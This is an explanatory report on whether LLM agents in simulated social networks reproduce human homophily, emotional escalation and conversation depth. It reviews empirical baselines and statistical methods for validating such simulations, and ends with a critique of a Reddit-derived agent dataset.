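# Whether language-model agents in simulated social networks reproduce homophily, emotional escalation and conversation, and how to test it

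## Simulated social networks and the human behaviour they are meant to copy

A simulated social network is a computer model of a platform such as Reddit or Twitter in which programs, called agents, take the place of users. In current versions, a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT, writes the posts and replies and decides whom each agent follows. Researchers use these simulations to study how opinions polarise, how quarrels spread, and what would change if a platform ranked its posts differently. The results apply to people only to the extent that the agents behave like them, which is easy to assume because their posts are so fluent.

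Simulated social networks can be checked against some regularities in how people behave online. People connect with others like themselves more often than they would by chance. People commonly believe that anger rises as an argument goes on. Conversations also have typical lengths, which are shorter than most regular Reddit readers would guess.

### One agent, one round

An LLM agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions and writes the text. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026), a study of personality in populations of these agents, prints its prompts in full. Its example agent is Alex_0, a 34-year-old nurse. This description is the agent's persona. It draws on scores for five personality traits, which the researchers turn into sentences. A score of 0.8 for openness becomes a line about curiosity and imagination, and 0.2 for agreeableness becomes a line calling Alex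 the opposite of considerate and cooperative. The model also has instructions to stay in character, write casual posts of at most 60 words and never mention being an AI.

When Alex's turn comes, the simulator (the program that runs the platform) builds a second prompt. It contains the topics under discussion, some of Alex's recent memories and a feed of numbered posts with usernames. The prompt ends with a menu of actions: post, reply to a numbered post, like one, follow or unfollow someone, or pass. The model answers with one line. If Alex replies, the simulator attaches the reply to the post, where other agents may see it later. If Alex follows someone, the simulator adds a link from Alex to that agent.

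A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the simulator has to put each agent's history back into the prompt every time. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) has a separate stage for restoring this history. *PolicySim* (2026), a sandbox for trying out platform policies, stores each memory with the round in which it arose, and the model periodically condenses a sample of recent memories into a long-term one.

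How time passes in a simulation is also a design choice. In the mobilisation study, a round is one visit to the app by one user. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), all agents act concurrently within a step, and each can make up to six requests to read or change something on the platform. When agents act at once, they can answer a reply only in a later step, so the number of steps limits how deep any conversation can go.

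The feed matters most, because it determines who meets whom. The ranking formula in *Disentangling Models from Personas* favours newer posts and those with more comments, with a fixed trade-off between the two, so a post needs ten times as many comments to rank level with one written 800 time units later. The researchers add random noise so that the agents do not all concentrate on the same few posts, and they move posts an agent has already commented on from its feed to a separate recap. These rules do not come from the language model, but they can all shape the resulting ties and threads.

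### Why language models replaced rules

Agent-based models simulate many individuals who follow rules or make choices, and whose behaviour together produces group patterns. They are decades older than LLMs. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan et al., 2023) describes the traditional methods as predefined rules, equations, random choice with set probabilities and, later, machine learning. The classic agent-based model is Thomas Schelling's segregation model of the early 1970s, in which households from two groups move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and segregated districts form.

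A rule-based agent in a simulated social network might store its opinion as a number and shift it towards its neighbours' numbers, but it cannot write an insult or respond to one. An LLM agent can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule, and it produces text that other agents can respond to. Studying arguments requires both abilities. A simulation also lets researchers run experiments that no platform would allow on its users, and repeat them at will.

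Using LLMs as agents makes it harder to tell what causes a simulation's results. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling*, recall that social scientists had two complaints about the older models, that the agents were too simple and that the models had too little contact with data. LLMs ease the first problem and may worsen the second. A modeller can read the rules of an older model but cannot tell why a network with billions of parameters gave a certain answer, and the answer may differ the next time. LLMs also tend towards stereotypes of the groups they impersonate. Their training text may already contain the interactions that a simulation is supposed to generate, in which case the agents replay a pattern instead of producing it. Nearly all these simulations also rely on personas, short written descriptions that drive the agents'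 behaviour, and *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) tests how much the outcomes change with the way researchers specify these personas.

Larooij and Törnberg also point out that when an agent-based model, whether old or new, reproduces a pattern, it shows one way the pattern could arise, and several other mechanisms may produce the same pattern. In Schelling's model, households segregate because of their preferences, but critics answered that the model leaves out the red-lining and structural racism of American cities. Studies of who befriends whom face the same problem.

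### Homophily and its sources

Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to be connected, or to interact, more than chance would produce. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), the standard review, found it in marriage, friendship, work, advice and acquaintance. Race was the deepest divide in the United States. Among adults who named at least two people with whom they discussed important matters, only 8% named anyone of another race, and random choice would have produced more than seven times as much mixing. In a Detroit survey, 38% of men's close friends were within two years of their own age, and 72% were within eight. Confidants showed about half the educational variety of the population. Their variety by sex was closer to the population's, at roughly 70%, partly because people count relatives among their confidants.

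Such figures have several causes. One is the mix of people someone happens to meet. American Protestants often marry other Protestants simply because there are so many of them. McPherson and colleagues call this part *baseline* homophily, and they call any homophily beyond it *inbreeding* homophily. Group sizes cannot explain why 80% of Jewish marriages were to other Jews, who made up less than 2% of the population.

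Inbreeding homophily can arise without any preference for similar people. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, give the example of schoolteachers, who are disproportionately women, and investment bankers, who are disproportionately men. Both will have friends mostly of their own sex even if they choose among their colleagues without regard to sex. Kossinets and Watts call this *induced* homophily, and reserve *choice* homophily for whatever goes beyond random mixing within the groups to which people belong. They followed 30,396 e-mail users at an American university through one academic year, covering about 7.2 million messages. Very similar pairs started writing to each other more often than average. But new ties also went heavily to friends of friends and to people who shared a class or another group, and similarity had helped to put those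 people within reach. Kossinets and Watts concluded that a modest preference for similar people, compounded over many rounds of tie formation, can produce striking homophily.

Social influence works in the reverse order, with people becoming more alike after they connect. Kossinets and Watts could set it aside because the traits they studied, such as age and sex, do not change under a friend's influence, whereas opinions, moods and vocabulary do.

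All of these causes have counterparts in a simulated network. An agent may follow another because its posts match the persona, or because the feed showed it nobody else. Because memories of other agents' posts go back into the prompt, two agents that follow each other may also come to write alike, even if neither chose the other for being similar. The order of events can distinguish these causes, which a snapshot of who follows whom at the end of a run cannot do. A simulator can log every step, while researchers have seldom had such histories for human networks.

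Human homophily online can be modest. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, grouped users by whether they had ever posted an abusive tweet and checked who followed whom. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 means all ties stay within groups, the score was 0.15 for people discussing news outlets and 0.125 for people discussing candidates in the 2018 midterm elections. They did not try to distinguish homophily from influence. A simulated network whose agents sort themselves almost perfectly would far exceed this human baseline.

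### Escalation, contagion and who is still talking

Escalation is a rise in negative emotion or hostility from turn to turn within one thread. Emotional contagion means that emotion in one message raises the chance of the same emotion in later ones. Most large studies measure hostility with a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely a text is to be abusive or hostile, and count comments above some threshold as toxic.

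On both Twitter and Reddit, toxic messages are more often followed by toxic replies than non-toxic messages are. Saveski and colleagues studied 1.18 million Twitter conversations and found that, in the news data, about 30% of replies to toxic tweets were toxic, against 18% of replies to non-toxic ones. *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (Shankaran and Sharma, 2024) reports 27.9% against 19.3% in about a million Reddit comments, and found that the comment directly above mattered more than those further up. Neither comparison proves that the first message caused the second, since an inflammatory topic can provoke both. Acquaintance seems to weaken the effect, as toxic replies on Twitter came more often from strangers than from users with a follow link to the person they answered.

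Comments can become more hostile on average deeper in a thread even when no user's mood changes, so a rising average is not enough to confirm the common belief that emotions escalate as threads get longer. Suppose a forum has calm users, 5% of whose comments are hostile, and combative users, 40% of whose comments are hostile. If combative users write a fifth of the direct comments on a post, 12% of those comments will be hostile. If most of the calm users have lost interest five levels down and combative users write three fifths of the comments there, 26% will be hostile, even though each group is still hostile at the same rate.

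Such departures do occur. *The Chilling* (2025), a study of attacks on journalists, sorted participants in reply threads into attackers, supporters and bystanders, and found supporters only in the early stages. Attackers and bystanders also became more toxic deeper in the threads. This looks like real escalation, but a group's average toxicity could also rise because its milder members, such as the milder bystanders, left first. Following the same individuals from one turn to the next avoids this problem.

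Data on whole threads can mislead in the same way. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*. Longer conversations were more toxic on almost all of the platforms. But when the researchers divided long threads into equal segments, toxicity stayed roughly level from the first to the last, even as fewer people took part and those who stayed wrote more. Only long threads have deep levels, and these threads tend to be more toxic, so average toxicity across all threads can rise with depth even if no single thread becomes more toxic. On Reddit, Shankaran and Sharma saw toxicity settle after the first three levels.

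The trend also depends on who labels the comments. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used 1.25 million news comments that human raters had judged individually. By the raters' votes, the toxic share fell by 0.12 percentage points with each reply level. When Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, labelled the same comments, the share rose by 0.93 points per level. The model treated the word "you" as a sign of hostility, and people use it more often deeper in an exchange. The human votes still showed contagion, since a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as any other reply.

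Studies of people therefore give clear evidence of emotional contagion but only weak evidence of escalation. Simulated agents that grew steadily angrier in every thread would match popular belief better than they matched the data.

### How long human conversations run

Thread depth is the number of reply steps between a comment and the post that began the thread. A direct comment has depth 1, and a reply to it has depth 2. Most human threads are short. *Characterizing behavioral trends in a community driven discussion platform* (Thukral, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) covered all of Reddit from August 2014 to July 2015, about 63.1 million posts. About 37% had no comments and another 14% had exactly one. *Deconstructing the structure of online conversations on Reddit* (Yu and Dhillon, 2022) sampled 250,000 posts that had at least one comment. The median post had six comments, and its longest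 chain of replies was three deep. *Quoting is not Citing* (2021) provides a rough parallel from Twitter, tracing chains of quotations rather than replies among French-speaking users. Three quarters of the trees held two or three tweets, and only 1% held more than 30.

A few threads are far larger than average. The largest in Yu and Dhillon's sample had 14,001 comments. *Modelling structure and predicting dynamics of discussion threads in online boards* (2018) found that thread sizes on Reddit come close to a power law, with about fifty times as many threads exceeding a given size as exceeding ten times that size. Threads also differ between communities. *Lévy Flights of the Collective Imagination* (2018) reported that at least half of all comments in r/news, r/science and r/The_Donald replied to other comments. Some of the deepest threads on Reddit are games in which users count to 1,000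 by replying to one another.

So shallow conversation alone doesn't mean a simulation has failed. A simulated forum is well within the human range if half its posts get at most one comment and few exchanges go past the third level. It would be odder if the forum had none of the rare giant threads, or if a copy of r/science had only direct comments on the original post.

### What "realistic" can mean

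Researchers compare simulations with human behaviour in two main ways. In manual validation, people read the output and judge whether it is realistic. Metadata-based validation uses recorded fields and automatic labels, such as timestamps, reply links and sentiment scores. A simulation that looks plausible to an observer has face validity, and Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies establish nothing more. A simulation has operational validity, a term they take from the simulation theorist Robert Sargent, if its measured output matches the real system closely enough for the model's purpose across the range of conditions it is intended for. Metadata do not guarantee operational validity. For example, a curve of rising anger computed from the simulation alone does not show whether human anger rises in the same way. Because the required match depends on the purpose, a network with realistic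 follow links but unrealistic arguments might be adequate for studying who sees whose posts but useless for studying quarrels.

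## How to measure homophily, emotional escalation and conversational depth

To test a simulation for operational validity, researchers compute the same quantities for the agents and for people. Most of these take only a few lines of code to compute, but it is harder to know what value chance alone would produce and whether a number means the same thing in the simulated and human networks.

### Counting ties within groups

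Suppose every account in a network is either liberal or conservative, and 80% of ties join two accounts on the same side. Some of that is baseline homophily, which comes from the sizes of the two groups alone. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defined a coefficient that allows for this. Let eᵢⱼ be the fraction of ties that run from group i to group j, aᵢ the fraction of ties that start in group i, and bᵢ the fraction that end there. The assortativity coefficient is

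r = (Σeᵢᵢ − Σaᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σaᵢbᵢ)

The sum of eᵢᵢ is the observed share of ties within groups. The sum of aᵢbᵢ is the share expected if tie-ends were paired at random. So r is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible.

In a hypothetical network, 70% of ties join two liberals, 10% join two conservatives and 20% are mixed. Each mixed tie has one end in each group, so liberals hold 80% of the tie-ends and conservatives 20%. Random pairing would put 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of ties within groups. The observed share is 80%, so the assortativity coefficient is r = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The raw 80% overstates segregation because random pairing alone would produce 68%.

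A negative r means ties cross group lines more often than expected by chance. The lowest possible value is often well above −1. In the invented network, even if every tie from a conservative led to a liberal, 60% of ties would still join two liberals, and r would be only −0.25.

Newman also showed how to estimate the standard error of r with the jackknife method. The researcher deletes one tie, recalculates r, restores the tie and repeats this for every tie in the network. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in r. For the race of sexual partners in a 1992 San Francisco survey, r was 0.621 with a standard error of 0.014. The method treats ties as independent, which is doubtful when hundreds of agents read the same feed.

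Other researchers measure homophily with ratios. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) divided the observed share of cross-group ties by the expected share. When there is homophily, this cross-group ratio is below 1, and the same-group ratio, calculated the same way for ties within groups, is above 1.

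Chang and colleagues calculate the expected share from the number of accounts in each group, whereas Newman uses tie-ends. The two expectations agree only if the groups average the same number of ties per account. Suppose liberals are 60% of the accounts in the invented network but hold 80% of the tie-ends because they have more ties on average. Random pairing of accounts would produce 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% mixed ties. The observed 20% gives a cross-group ratio of 0.20 / 0.48 = 0.42 and a same-group ratio of 0.80 / 0.52 = 1.54. If liberals were 80% of accounts, the ratios would be 0.63 and 1.18. In both cases r is 0.375.

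The cross-group ratio and r can give opposite results for the same network. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, compared agents on the chatbot network Chirper.ai that had written at least four toxic posts with agents that had written none. The cross-group ratio was 1.66, which means more mixing than chance, but r was 0.10, which means less mixing than chance. This could happen if toxic agents held more than their share of ties. For example, if a tenth of accounts held 30% of tie-ends and 36% of ties were mixed, the cross-group ratio would be 2 and r would be 0.14. A homophily figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports the group sizes and how it calculated the mixing expected by chance.

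Researchers can build a null model by shuffling instead of using a formula. *Are the different layers of a social network conveying the same information?* (2018) kept every tie in place, reshuffled the attributes among the people 100 times and recalculated homophily each time. It classed homophily as very strong if the real value exceeded 95% of the shuffled values.

A simulator's logs allow a stricter null model. For each follow, the researcher can draw a random account from those the agent's feed had just shown. Any homophily in these random draws comes from the feed, and only homophily above that level can come from the agent's choice.

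### Similarity between texts

Counting ties within groups works for party or sex. For interests and style, researchers usually compare texts. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, 384 of them in the model Hashemi and Macy used, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists u and v is their cosine, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), where u · v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers and |u| is the square root of the sum of u's squared numbers. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. To represent a whole agent, Hashemi and Macy averaged the embeddings of all its posts.

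A high cosine is hard to define. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, checked their embedding model on pairs of sentences whose similarity people had rated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median human rating was 0.42 for pairs with cosines between 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.60 for pairs with cosines between 0.6 and 0.7. By that standard, two texts with a cosine of 0.6 have a good deal in common.

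*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same embedding model to test whether agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, wrote about the interests in their self-descriptions. As a baseline, the paper shuffled posts and comments among agents, so that each text was paired with an arbitrary agent's description. These shuffled pairs had a median cosine of 0.49, and 5% exceeded 0.698. A cosine of 0.6 is therefore unremarkable on Moltbook, probably because agents on one forum write about similar things in similar ways.

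The baseline has to come from the same collection of texts. This matters more when each agent's posts are averaged, because the average of hundreds of posts moves closer to the platform average, which makes any two prolific agents look alike.

### Choice or influence

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts with the parents' question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey inspired him. Or both might be thrill-seekers who became friends through a shared love of roller-coasters, and Ian would have jumped anyway.

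If nobody recorded who is a thrill-seeker, observation alone cannot show whether Joey influenced Ian to jump. Joey's jump is evidence that he is a thrill-seeker. Because thrill-seekers befriend each other, it is also evidence that his friend Ian is one, and so is likely to jump too. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if Joey has no effect on Ian.

Shalizi and Thomas also showed that a popular test for influence, based on one-way friendships, can give a false positive. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, and Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's, researchers take this as evidence of influence. Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network where similar people connected and nobody influenced anybody.

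Researchers can better separate homophily from influence by measuring similarity only in posts that both agents wrote before the tie formed, because the tie cannot have caused that similarity. If they use a whole year of posts, they count everything the agents later picked up from each other as a reason for connecting. Even the moment of following may be too late a cut-off, because an agent can read and answer another's posts for weeks first. Where the logs allow, the cut-off should be the first time one agent saw the other's posts.

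Influence then shows up as growth in similarity after the tie forms. Measuring it requires a comparison with unconnected pairs that started out equally similar, because otherwise a whole platform drifting towards one style would look like influence. *Detecting Social Influence in Event Cascades by Comparing Discriminative Rankers* (2018) describes a test that shuffles the order in which people did something, such as adopting a product. If friends act alike only because they are similar, the order should not matter, so researchers attribute any correlation that shuffling removes to influence. *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds* (2016) describes another test, in which researchers randomise the ties between people and subtract the overlap that remains. On Facebook data, this test detected influence in some groups and homophily in others.

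Simulations allow better tests than any of these. Researchers can make one agent do something and see whether its friends copy it, which Shalizi and Thomas point out is usually impossible with people. They can also rerun the simulation with follows assigned at random, which rules out choice of whom to follow. Or they can let agents follow whomever they like but keep the followed accounts' posts out of their feeds, which rules out most influence. Researchers also have each agent's persona on record, so fewer traits are hidden than in human data. If the population mixes several language models, the model behind each agent is a trait as well.

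### How programs label hostility, and how they go wrong

To measure escalation, researchers need a label for every message. There are usually too many messages to read, so they can use a toxicity classifier or an LLM judge. Toxicity classifiers are models trained on texts that people have rated. Hashemi and Macy used Google's Perspective API and counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.5. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to categorise messages using a given definition. Feng and colleagues used one to label each message's sentiment and main emotion and to flag conflict, which they defined as open antagonism towards another agent.

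*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which tend to blur real differences, from systematic errors, which push labels in one direction for certain topics, styles or groups. Both can distort a result even when the labels agree well with human ones.

Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a comparison is biased. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a comparison is unbiased only if the errors average to zero for every combination of the variables being compared. In a study of escalation, one of those variables is depth. Suppose 10% of comments are hostile at every depth, and a program catches all of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless comments at depth 1 and 8% of those at depth 5, where people address each other more directly. The measured share of hostile comments rises from 11.8%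 to 17.2%, so hostility seems to increase with depth when it doesn't, although the program is right at least 92% of the time at both depths. Yue and Vance found an error of this kind in news comments, where Claude Haiku tends to treat the word "you" as hostile.

The same problem arises in comparing agents with people if a classifier works better on one group's text than on the other's. A classifier can also do worse on text that differs from its training examples. This is called domain shift, and Tomašević and colleagues list it among the limits of their toxicity scores.

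Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors overturn a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models they tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect. For results near the threshold of statistical significance, the rate approached 70%. Better models led to fewer wrong conclusions, and models have improved since 2025. But the rate of wrong conclusions depended much more on the task than on the model's accuracy, and hardly at all on the wording of the prompt.

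Their most useful finding is that 100 human-labelled messages, with no machine labels, produced false positives about 10% of the time, while combining human and machine labels without a statistical correction produced them 30% to 40% of the time. For escalation, it makes sense to have people label messages from every depth, in both the simulated and the human data, to detect errors that vary with depth or source.

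A check of an LLM judge has to cover the labels that the conclusion depends on. Feng and colleagues tested their judge on posts from a token-trading scheme, which a simple text search could identify with certainty, and it identified them almost perfectly. That result is little evidence of whether the judge recognises conflict. Hashemi and Macy had a second model relabel 5,000 political posts, and it agreed with the first on about 95%. The labels are therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of one model, but both models could share a bias.

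### Three tests for escalation

Once the messages are labelled, the most direct test of escalation follows each speaker through a thread. A simple version models the hostility of speaker s in their kth message as αₛ + βk plus noise, where αₛ is that speaker's usual level and β is the average change per message. The invented forum of calm and combative users described earlier would have a β of 0, even though the share of hostile comments rose as the calm users left. Speakers who post only once don't help estimate β, so the test misses anyone who posts one angry message and leaves. In a simulation, the activity settings partly determine who comes back, so the agents who drop out may differ from the people who do.

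Another test measures contagion by comparing how often conflict follows a message that contains conflict with how often it follows any other message. On Moltbook, Feng and colleagues found conflict in 13.7% of comments when the post contained conflict and in 3.6% when it did not. A provocative topic can cause conflict in both a post and its comments, so it is fairer to compare replies to hostile and calm comments under the same post.

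Hostility can be contagious without escalating. Suppose a reply is hostile 30% of the time after a hostile comment and 10% of the time after a calm one, so a hostile comment triples the risk of a hostile reply. If 5% of direct comments on a post are hostile, the share at the next level is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 11%. It rises to 12.2% one level further down and settles at 12.5%. With the same reply rates, a thread that starts at 12.5% stays there at every depth, and a thread that starts at 30% falls to 16% at the next level.

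The depth-shuffle permutation test checks whether hostility rises with depth more than it would if depth made no difference. The researcher calculates the correlation between depth and hostility, shuffles the depths among the messages many times, and compares the real correlation with the shuffled ones. The result depends on which messages take part in the shuffle. Consider 200 invented messages:

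| Depth | Messages | Hostile | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (posts) | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 2 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The rank correlation between depth and hostility is 0.21. Shuffling the depths of all 200 messages would rarely produce a value above 0.14, so the rise would be statistically significant. But hostility doesn't rise after the first comment. The whole correlation comes from the gap in hostility between posts and comments, which is unsurprising because a post opens a subject while a comment reacts to somebody.

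The right procedure leaves the posts at depth 0 and shuffles depths only among the comments. The shuffled correlations then centre on 0.21, not 0, and the unshuffled correlation lies in the middle of them. Tomašević and colleagues seem to have done this with their simulated forum. Their shuffled correlations lay between 0.121 and 0.127, and the unshuffled one was 0.122.

Shuffling comments across threads can still produce a false positive because long threads are more toxic. Shuffling within each thread solves this, but researchers also need the same-speaker test to account for calm users leaving. The shuffle test can also miss real escalation in a forum where most threads end after one or two comments, because there are too few deep comments to detect even a marked rise.

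### Measuring conversation

Reciprocity is the share of ties that run both ways, and it depends on whether one counts ties or pairs. Suppose that in 100 connected pairs of accounts, 20 pairs follow each other and 80 have a follow in only one direction. That makes 120 follows, 40 of which are returned, so reciprocity is 33% if one counts ties but 20% if one counts pairs. What counts as a tie matters even more. Hashemi and Macy report 42.8% for follows on Chirper.ai, and Feng and colleagues report 2.9% for comments on Moltbook. An agent can follow an account with one action but has to write something to comment, so these figures do not show that one population is more sociable than the other.

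Two measures of depth are the deepest level each thread reaches and the share of comments that reply to other comments. The share is less sensitive to a few very large threads. Repeated pairs are pairs of accounts that interact more than once in a set period, which was 30 days for Tomašević and colleagues. A longer period gives accounts more chances to meet again, so both networks need the same period. A returned reply is a comment that gets a direct answer from the person it addressed. This is the strictest of these measures, since two accounts can comment on each other in different threads without having an exchange.

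All of them suffer when the data leaves out the ends of long threads. Suppose ten posts, nine with one unanswered comment each. Under the tenth, the author and one commenter take turns for eight comments, each answering the last. Here is what researchers would measure if their data stopped at a certain depth:

| | All comments | Stops at depth 3 | Stops at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per thread | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
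| Deepest level | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Returned replies | 7 of 17 (41%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 0 of 10 |
| Repeated pairs | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Stopping at depth 3 removes five comments and cuts the returned-reply rate by more than half, but it does not change the share of repeated pairs. If only the human data is missing the deeper comments, the agents will look more talkative than people when they are not. A simulation that stops on day 30 also misses replies, because comments from the last day have had little time to attract answers.

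Researchers also have to treat posts without comments the same way in the real and simulated networks. Yu and Dhillon left such posts out of their Reddit sample, so a simulation that counts them will seem less conversational by comparison.

### Making the comparison fair

Human data should come from a similar platform and cover similar topics over the same length of time. Tomašević and colleagues simulated one forum on Voat, a Reddit-like site, for 30 days at a time and compared the simulations with 30-day windows of data from the same forum.

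A benchmark borrowed from another paper may not measure the same thing. Hashemi and Macy compare the political assortativity of Chirper.ai, 0.13, with a human value of 0.58 that they credit to Newman. The closest figures in Newman's paper are for non-political assortativity: 0.586 for American college football, where teams mostly play others in their own conference, and 0.574 for the ages of married couples.

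*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) argues that neither raters' impressions nor aggregate statistics can show whether a model reproduces the behaviour of individual users, and compares the model's output with what those users did.

Researchers also tune, or calibrate, a simulation by adjusting settings such as how often agents post until the output resembles human data. Comparing the result with the same data is a weak test, so Tomašević and colleagues took their settings from 10 windows of Voat data and tested the simulation on 30 others. This guards against fitting the quirks of particular months, but a match on something the researchers set directly is still weak evidence. For example, if they choose how many new agents arrive each day, that choice largely determines the number of users. Better evidence comes from quantities that no setting controls directly, such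 as how often the same two agents talk again. Researchers also can't hold back forum data that the language model may already have been trained on.

Two runs with identical settings will differ, because language models choose words partly at random and one early reply can set off a long exchange. Agents within a run react to one another, so 30 runs of 600 agents give 30 independent observations, not 18,000. The confidence interval for a mean is x̄ ± t · s / √n, where x̄ is the average across runs, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of runs. For 30 runs and 99% confidence, t is about 2.76. The Voat simulation averaged 593 posts per run with a standard deviation of 32.1, so the interval is 593 ± 16.

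Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of a match, because fewer runs give wider intervals, which are more likely to overlap. Tomašević and colleagues calculated that, even with 30 runs and 30 human windows, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.91 standard deviations. To claim similarity, a researcher should say in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the interval for the difference stays below that size.

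To find out what produces a pattern, researchers remove one component at a time. Chang and colleagues gave their model one demographic attribute at a time. In a separate test, they shuffled attributes among the personas so that party was no longer correlated with race or religion, and the model still sorted people mainly by party. Tomašević and colleagues replaced their personas with neutral ones. This cut average toxicity by 47%, but removing only the political leanings made little difference.

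Researchers can also test a simulation by changing details that should not affect its results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same persona in different layouts, such as a paragraph and a table, and had them play a repeated game in which they could cooperate or cheat. Changing only the layout shifted the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another. Ye and colleagues conclude that the strength of a claim should depend on how many such checks it has survived. They would require the least checking for studies that only explore possibilities and the most for studies that recommend a policy.

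Removing components one at a time can miss a cause if another component can produce the same effect. If the personas and the feed can each sort agents by party without the other, homophily will persist when either is removed, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Detecting this error requires a run with both removed.

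## Agents built from Reddit and Twitter discussions, checked by hand and by sentiment scores

Comparing a simulated network with a real one requires human data that a simulator can use. *Social Graph Inference Reddit* (2025), a dataset from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, condenses Reddit discussions of technology, climate change and COVID-19 into 54 "agents" and infers which agents follow which. The researchers read 105 chains of messages to judge whether the agents behaved realistically. They reported that similar agents talked to each other, that emotions rose in arguments and that most conversations soon ended. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers built the chains and whether people or language models wrote the messages.

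### From Reddit users to agents

Each agent in this dataset is a group of Reddit users who write about similar things, not a program that writes. The researchers pooled each user's posts and comments, grouped the users with topic modelling (which sorts texts by the subjects their words suggest) and sentence embeddings, and gave each group a category by hand, such as informative or supportive. This produced 33 technology agents, 14 climate agents and 7 COVID agents, with names like MaskUsage, LongCovid and ScienceTrust. Each agent has a profile of typical keywords and emotions.

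Filtering removed 95% of the comments from the Reddit COVID data, which began with 262,912 posts and 3.3 million comments, or about 12.6 comments per post. The researchers removed bots and off-topic material and kept only the first ten comments in each thread, which left 4.5 per post. They then removed users with too few interactions and, finally, comments that had been deleted. This left 156,817 comments on 83,767 posts, fewer than two per post.

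Reddit has no public record of who follows whom, so the researchers inferred it from comments by counting the time periods in which one user replied to another. Replies in three or more periods made a "for sure" follow, replies in two made a "maybe", and anything less made no tie. In their prose, though not in their formula, a single interaction can also make a "maybe". They state this rule for users, but the nodes in their networks are agents. If they applied it directly to agents, GeneralChat would follow MaskUsage "for sure" if three strangers from the GeneralChat group each answered a MaskUsage user once, in different periods.

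### The 105 chains

The researchers built the chains they read from topic similarity, not from replies. Within each post and its comments, they linked any two messages whose topics had a cosine similarity above 0.1, from the earlier message to the later one. This threshold is low. If a message's topics are recorded as shares, a message that is 90% about masks and 10% about diet has a cosine similarity of 0.22 with one that is 10% about masks and 90% about diet. Two people who commented under the same post but never replied to each other can therefore be neighbours in a chain.

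When a message had links to several later ones, the researchers copied the chain so that each copy ran in a single line. They then ranked the chains by length and read the 35 longest in each domain. This can make the sample much less varied than 35 separate conversations would be. Suppose a post has seven comments, all similar enough to be linked to one another and to the post. A chain from the post to the last comment can include or skip each of the six comments between them, which gives 2⁶ = 64 different chains. One of these chains has seven comments, six have six, 15 have five and 20 have four, so a single post could supply all 35 chains for its domain. The researchers do not say whether they limited the number of chains per post.

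They read the chains to answer seven questions: whether agents commented meaningfully over time, whether interacting agents had similar profiles, why two agents interacted more after a particular exchange, whether discussion spread among similar agents, whether sentiment followed known patterns, whether any exchanges lasted several turns, and whether the topic stayed the same.

The answers were mostly favourable. Replies came soon after a post, then became less frequent. Agents mostly interacted with others similar to them in tone, emotion and style, and did so more often once they had replied to each other. Informational exchanges stayed calm, while arguments often grew more frustrated or negative. Most chains had no more than six or seven comments, and about half involved only one agent. The researchers report that sentiment analysis of the metadata "mostly confirms" the emotional patterns.

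### Whose words the readers saw

People, not a language model, appear to have written the messages in the dataset, although the researchers describe their aim as checking whether "generated agent behavior" looks human. They built the dataset from publicly available Reddit posts and comments, and none of the processing steps they list produces new text. The last steps add emotion labels, profiles and inferred follows. The climate discussions go back to 2009, long before language models could have taken part. The researchers also offer the dataset as a baseline for testing simulations, including those with LLM agents.

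So Reddit users almost certainly wrote the text in the chains, though some may have had a chatbot write part of it in recent years. The reading is therefore evidence about people, after heavy filtering and regrouping, and is not evidence of whether LLM agents show homophily or escalation.

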